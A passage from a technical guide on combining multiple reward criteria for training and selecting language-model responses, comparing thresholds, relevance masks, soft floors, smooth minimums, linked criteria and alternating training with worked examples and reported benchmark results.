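Noisy judges weaken this protection. If scoring errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.10, A passes a floor of 0.5 about 16 per cent of the time. Among eight such responses with independent errors, at least one passes 75 per cent of the time, and the gate may well select it. Averaging four independent ratings of each response lowers the chance that at least one passes to about 17 per cent.

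*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sets its threshold from labelled responses. A reward model for harmlessness gave scores from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged that over 90 per cent of the responses scoring −12 or higher were harmless, which makes −12 a reasonable floor. The paper's method, SITAlign, maximizes one criterion during generation while holding the others above their thresholds. On a safety dataset, its win-or-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, was 22.3 per cent higher than that of a leading decoding method that uses weighted sums.

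SITAlign applies its thresholds to expected scores, so a good continuation can make up for a bad one. This is weaker than requiring each response to meet a minimum score. A policy that gave A to 80 per cent of users and B to the rest would have an average harmlessness of exactly 0.5.

A minimum standard can also be part of the training reward. *GDPO* trains models to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens and gives the length reward only when the answer is correct, so a short wrong answer scores nothing. If correctness and length were each worth one point independently, a short wrong answer would score as much as a long correct one.

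With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and separately normalized rewards, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer raised accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Accuracy also improved on two of the other four benchmarks. The condition shifted the balance between accuracy and length where moderate changes in weight had not. It was helped by the fact that correctness could be tested exactly.

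### A gate that only decides relevance

A gate can also choose which criteria apply, without weighting them. If S(x) is the set of criteria relevant to prompt x, the rule selects the response with the highest value of

$$\min_{k \in S(x)} r_k(x,y)$$

On the two-part arithmetic question, this relevance mask drops warmth. The terse, correct response then scores 0.95 and the padded one 0.45, so the correct answer ranks higher. For a message from someone who has just lost a job, the mask keeps warmth, so a cold response scores badly.

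The mask must keep every mandatory criterion, even when a prompt looks innocuous. The hazardous garlic oil recipe scores 0.95 against the alternative's 0.85 if harmlessness is masked, but 0.00 against 0.85 if harmlessness is always included. The mask also makes the judgement easier, since people can usually say whether warmth matters to a question more consistently than they can give it a weight.

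### Multiplying by a soft floor

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe SearchLLM, which writes answers for the search page of the social platform RedNote. Its reward separates mandatory criteria, such as factual grounding and format, from behavioural ones, such as richness and putting the answer first. With m mandatory scores s_i and behavioural scores s′_i, the reward is

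$$R = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta}\Big) \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s'_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The first factor is a geometric mean, which this reference classes as a soft floor. The constant δ, set to 0.01, keeps the logarithm finite when a score is zero. The paper calls the aggregation "gated", but the weights come from experts and don't depend on the prompt.

If harmlessness is the only mandatory criterion, the drain answers score 0.386 for A, 0.541 for B and 0.431 for C, so B wins. The hazardous garlic oil recipe scores 0.009 and the safe one 0.808. But a single failure lowers the geometric mean less as the number of mandatory criteria grows. If one mandatory score is 0 and the others are 1, the first factor is 0.01 with one criterion, 0.40 with five and 0.63 with ten. Wu and colleagues list six judged mandatory criteria besides the format checks. With seven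 in total, a response that failed one completely would keep about half its reward. Using the lowest mandatory score or the product of the scores as the first factor would be stricter.

They compared this reward with a weighted sum of the same scores, starting from the same fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Criteria | Starting model | Weighted sum | Soft floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory: basic quality | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
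| Mandatory: no hallucination | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Mandatory: format | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Understanding the query | 0.917 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| Use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Richness | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The soft floor did better on six of the seven groups. The weighted sum's final scores on all three mandatory groups are above the starting model's, although Wu and colleagues say that it improved behaviour at the expense of the mandatory criteria. The soft floor's largest gain was in the use of evidence, a behavioural criterion. The reward system that trained the policies also produced these scores, but human experts preferred the soft-floor policy's answers in a blind comparison on 1,000 queries.

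In a live test, the new model raised the share of answers that users spent time reading by 1.03 per cent and cut repeat searches by 2.81 per cent. The only comparison was with the fine-tuned model already in production, so the test doesn't show how much the soft floor contributed.

### Penalizing uneven scores

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, replace the average of *GDPO*'s z-scores with the smooth minimum described earlier, with k = 1/τ. When a response's z-scores differ by much less than 1/k, its combined score is approximately

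$$\mu - \frac{k}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of those z-scores across the criteria. The second term is the penalty on variance. The rule approaches the average as k falls to 0 and the minimum as k grows. It also leaves out criteria that don't apply to the prompt, so it includes a relevance mask.

In most of the medical experiments, k rises from 0.5 to 2 during training. On the drain question, this would change the winner:

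| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | −0.33 | **−0.08** | −0.27 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.52 | **−0.33** |

Montero and colleagues also tried subtracting the variance directly from the mean, but this can lower the combined score when one criterion improves. With a penalty of 1 on the variance, z-scores of 0 and 3 give 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75, while two zeros give 0. The smooth minimum always rises when any z-score rises.

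They trained Qwen2.5 models on medical checklists with 5 to 17 criteria per prompt and tested them on HealthBench. The table shows averages over five runs. "Best" is each run's highest-scoring checkpoint, and "final" is the last one.

| Rule | 3B best | 3B final | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of z-scores | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
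| Minimum z-score | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Smooth minimum | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |

This comparison of averaging with a response-level minimum is fairer than most because the first three rules share their criteria, judge and training method. The smooth minimum's clearest advantage is that its performance declined less late in training. A developer who kept the best checkpoint would gain much less from using it, and almost nothing at 3 billion parameters. At the best 14-billion-parameter checkpoint, the judge's overall score was also close to the smooth minimum, given the variation between runs.

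A weighted average could narrow the gap further if the priority weights are applied after z-scoring, which cancels any weights applied before it. In single runs at 7 billion parameters, applying the weights afterwards raised the average's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, compared with 0.204 for the smooth minimum.

The choice of k needs care. In another set of single runs, starting at 1.0 instead of 0.5 lowered the final score from 0.204 to zero, though part of the drop may be random variation between runs. Montero and colleagues chose k using final scores at 7 billion parameters, without a separate development set, and used the same value at the other two sizes.

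Another test simulated a noisy judge by corrupting one criterion's labels. At the highest noise level, that criterion got 2.10 times an equal share of the weight under the minimum and 1.19 times under the smooth minimum. Neither rule detects that the criterion is unreliable. The method also sets no absolute standard, because z-scores compare responses to the same prompt.

### Criteria that depend on one another

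Sometimes a criterion should count only if another holds. A checklist might reward a clear explanation of a study, but the explanation is worth little if it gets the finding wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, model such links with a method called GEAR. If p_i is the judge's score on criterion i, the adjusted score is

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

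where Pa(i) contains the criteria on which i depends. The retention factor λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies at all. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

Suppose the explanation scores 0.9 for clarity and 0.2 for getting the finding right. With a strong prerequisite, the clarity score becomes 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.324. In the drain example, making harmlessness a strong prerequisite for helpfulness lowers A's helpfulness score from 0.95 to 0.494 and B's only from 0.60 to 0.552. Even with a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, B then scores higher overall than A, 0.587 to 0.485.

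Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO and changed only the aggregation rule. Scores are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Same links, all-or-nothing | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, links written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The all-or-nothing version did worse than the plain sum. A hard condition worked in *GDPO*, where software could check correctness, but here an 8-billion-parameter judge decided whether each prerequisite held, and one wrong verdict could cancel valid credit. Developers who want a simpler method could use the one in the third row, which adds the conditions to the wording of each criterion. It gave more than half of GEAR's improvement without a new aggregation formula.

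The choice of links also matters. On the medical benchmark, randomly rearranging them lowered the score from 62.9 to 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7. A language model proposes the links before training, using only the prompt and checklist. Two annotators found 91.7 per cent of 180 sampled links valid, but the audit didn't measure how many links the model had missed.

GEAR can still remove too much credit. When the judge considered both a criterion and its prerequisite met, GEAR kept on average 27 per cent of the criterion's score. A single met prerequisite with no prerequisites of its own would leave at least half the score, so the larger losses must come from several or chained prerequisites. In cases that people labelled, GEAR kept 65 per cent and the all-or-nothing version kept 23 per cent.

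### Training on one class of criteria at a time

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, 2026) sorts the checklist into five classes, including accuracy and completeness, and trains on one class per stage instead of using a fixed weighted sum of all criteria. Within each class, the method still uses a weighted average.

Lan argues that averaging weakens the training signal. If the classes have equal variance σ², correlation ρ and weights β_m, their weighted average has variance

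$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_m \beta_m^2\Big)$$

With five equal weights and ρ = 0.2, this is 0.36σ². But GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so a smaller spread doesn't by itself weaken the update. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the gains in the experiments.

On HealthBench, alternating raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.556 to 0.576. Scores also rose from 0.690 to 0.716 at 4 billion parameters, from 0.750 to 0.761 at 8 billion and from 0.762 to 0.788 at 14 billion. These scores came from the reward model used in training. Alternating also took roughly half as long per step.

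The order of the classes matters too. At 4 billion parameters, random orders scored 0.712 on average. Choosing the next class at each stage by a search on 20 per cent of the data raised the score to 0.738 and increased training time by about a fifth. Each search used every class three times in 15 stages, so the classes were weighted almost equally over time.

Alternating offers no minimum standard. Only the drift penalty discourages the policy from losing accuracy while it trains on completeness.

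### What each rule adds to the tuning

| Rule | Choices to make | Who should make them |
|---|---|---|
| Power mean | Exponent and a common zero | Developers, from people's choices between balanced and uneven responses |
| Floor | Mandatory criteria, thresholds and a fallback | Safety or subject experts, using labelled responses |
| Relevance mask with minimum | Which criteria apply to each kind of prompt | People who know the users' requests |
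| Soft floor | Mandatory criteria, δ and behavioural weights | Experts for the criteria and weights, engineers for δ |
| Smooth minimum | k and its schedule | Engineers, on separate validation prompts |
| Linked criteria | Links and retention factors | A model can propose the links, but experts should check them |
| Alternating classes | Classes, order and length of stages | Engineers, with experts checking the classes |

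Engineers shouldn't set a safety threshold by maximizing the average score, because rare failures barely affect it.

### From the task to a rule

1. **How costly is one bad response?** Put a floor on any criterion where a failure would be unacceptable however good the rest of the response is. Suppose unsafe responses like A and acceptable ones like C are equally common, with true harmlessness scores of 0.40 and 0.66 and scoring errors of 0.10. If accepting an unsafe response costs c times as much as rejecting an acceptable one, the best floor is 0.53 + 0.038 ln c. For c = 20, this is about 0.65, which lets through under 1 per cent of the unsafe responses but also rejects more than 40 per cent of the acceptable ones. If that is too many, improve the judge before lowering the floor.
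2. **Are all the criteria relevant to every prompt?** If some are irrelevant to certain prompts, mask them there, but never mask a mandatory criterion. If they always matter but to different degrees, train a gate. If their importance hardly varies, fixed weights are enough.
3. **Are the remaining scores comparable?** If people can say how many points on one criterion are worth a point on another, use a weighted average. The minimum also requires equal scores to be about equally acceptable, and a power mean requires a meaningful common zero. If none of these holds, keep the floors and rank the passing responses on one main criterion.
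4. **How noisy is each judge?** If a second scoring often changes which criterion is lowest, average several ratings or stay with a weighted average. Use hard floors where software can check the criterion, and consider a soft floor where only a judge can. If the scores are stable and people prefer balanced responses, try a smooth minimum and choose k on validation prompts.

For the household assistant, these steps lead to a floor on harmlessness followed by a gate. A floor of 0.5 selects answer C and a floor of 0.7 selects answer B, so the experts should read both answers before they set the floor. For arithmetic, where answers can be checked exactly, the assistant can require a correct answer and ignore warmth. In emotional-support conversations like those in MINT, practical help and warmth both matter at every turn, so a smooth minimum of the two is worth testing against their average.
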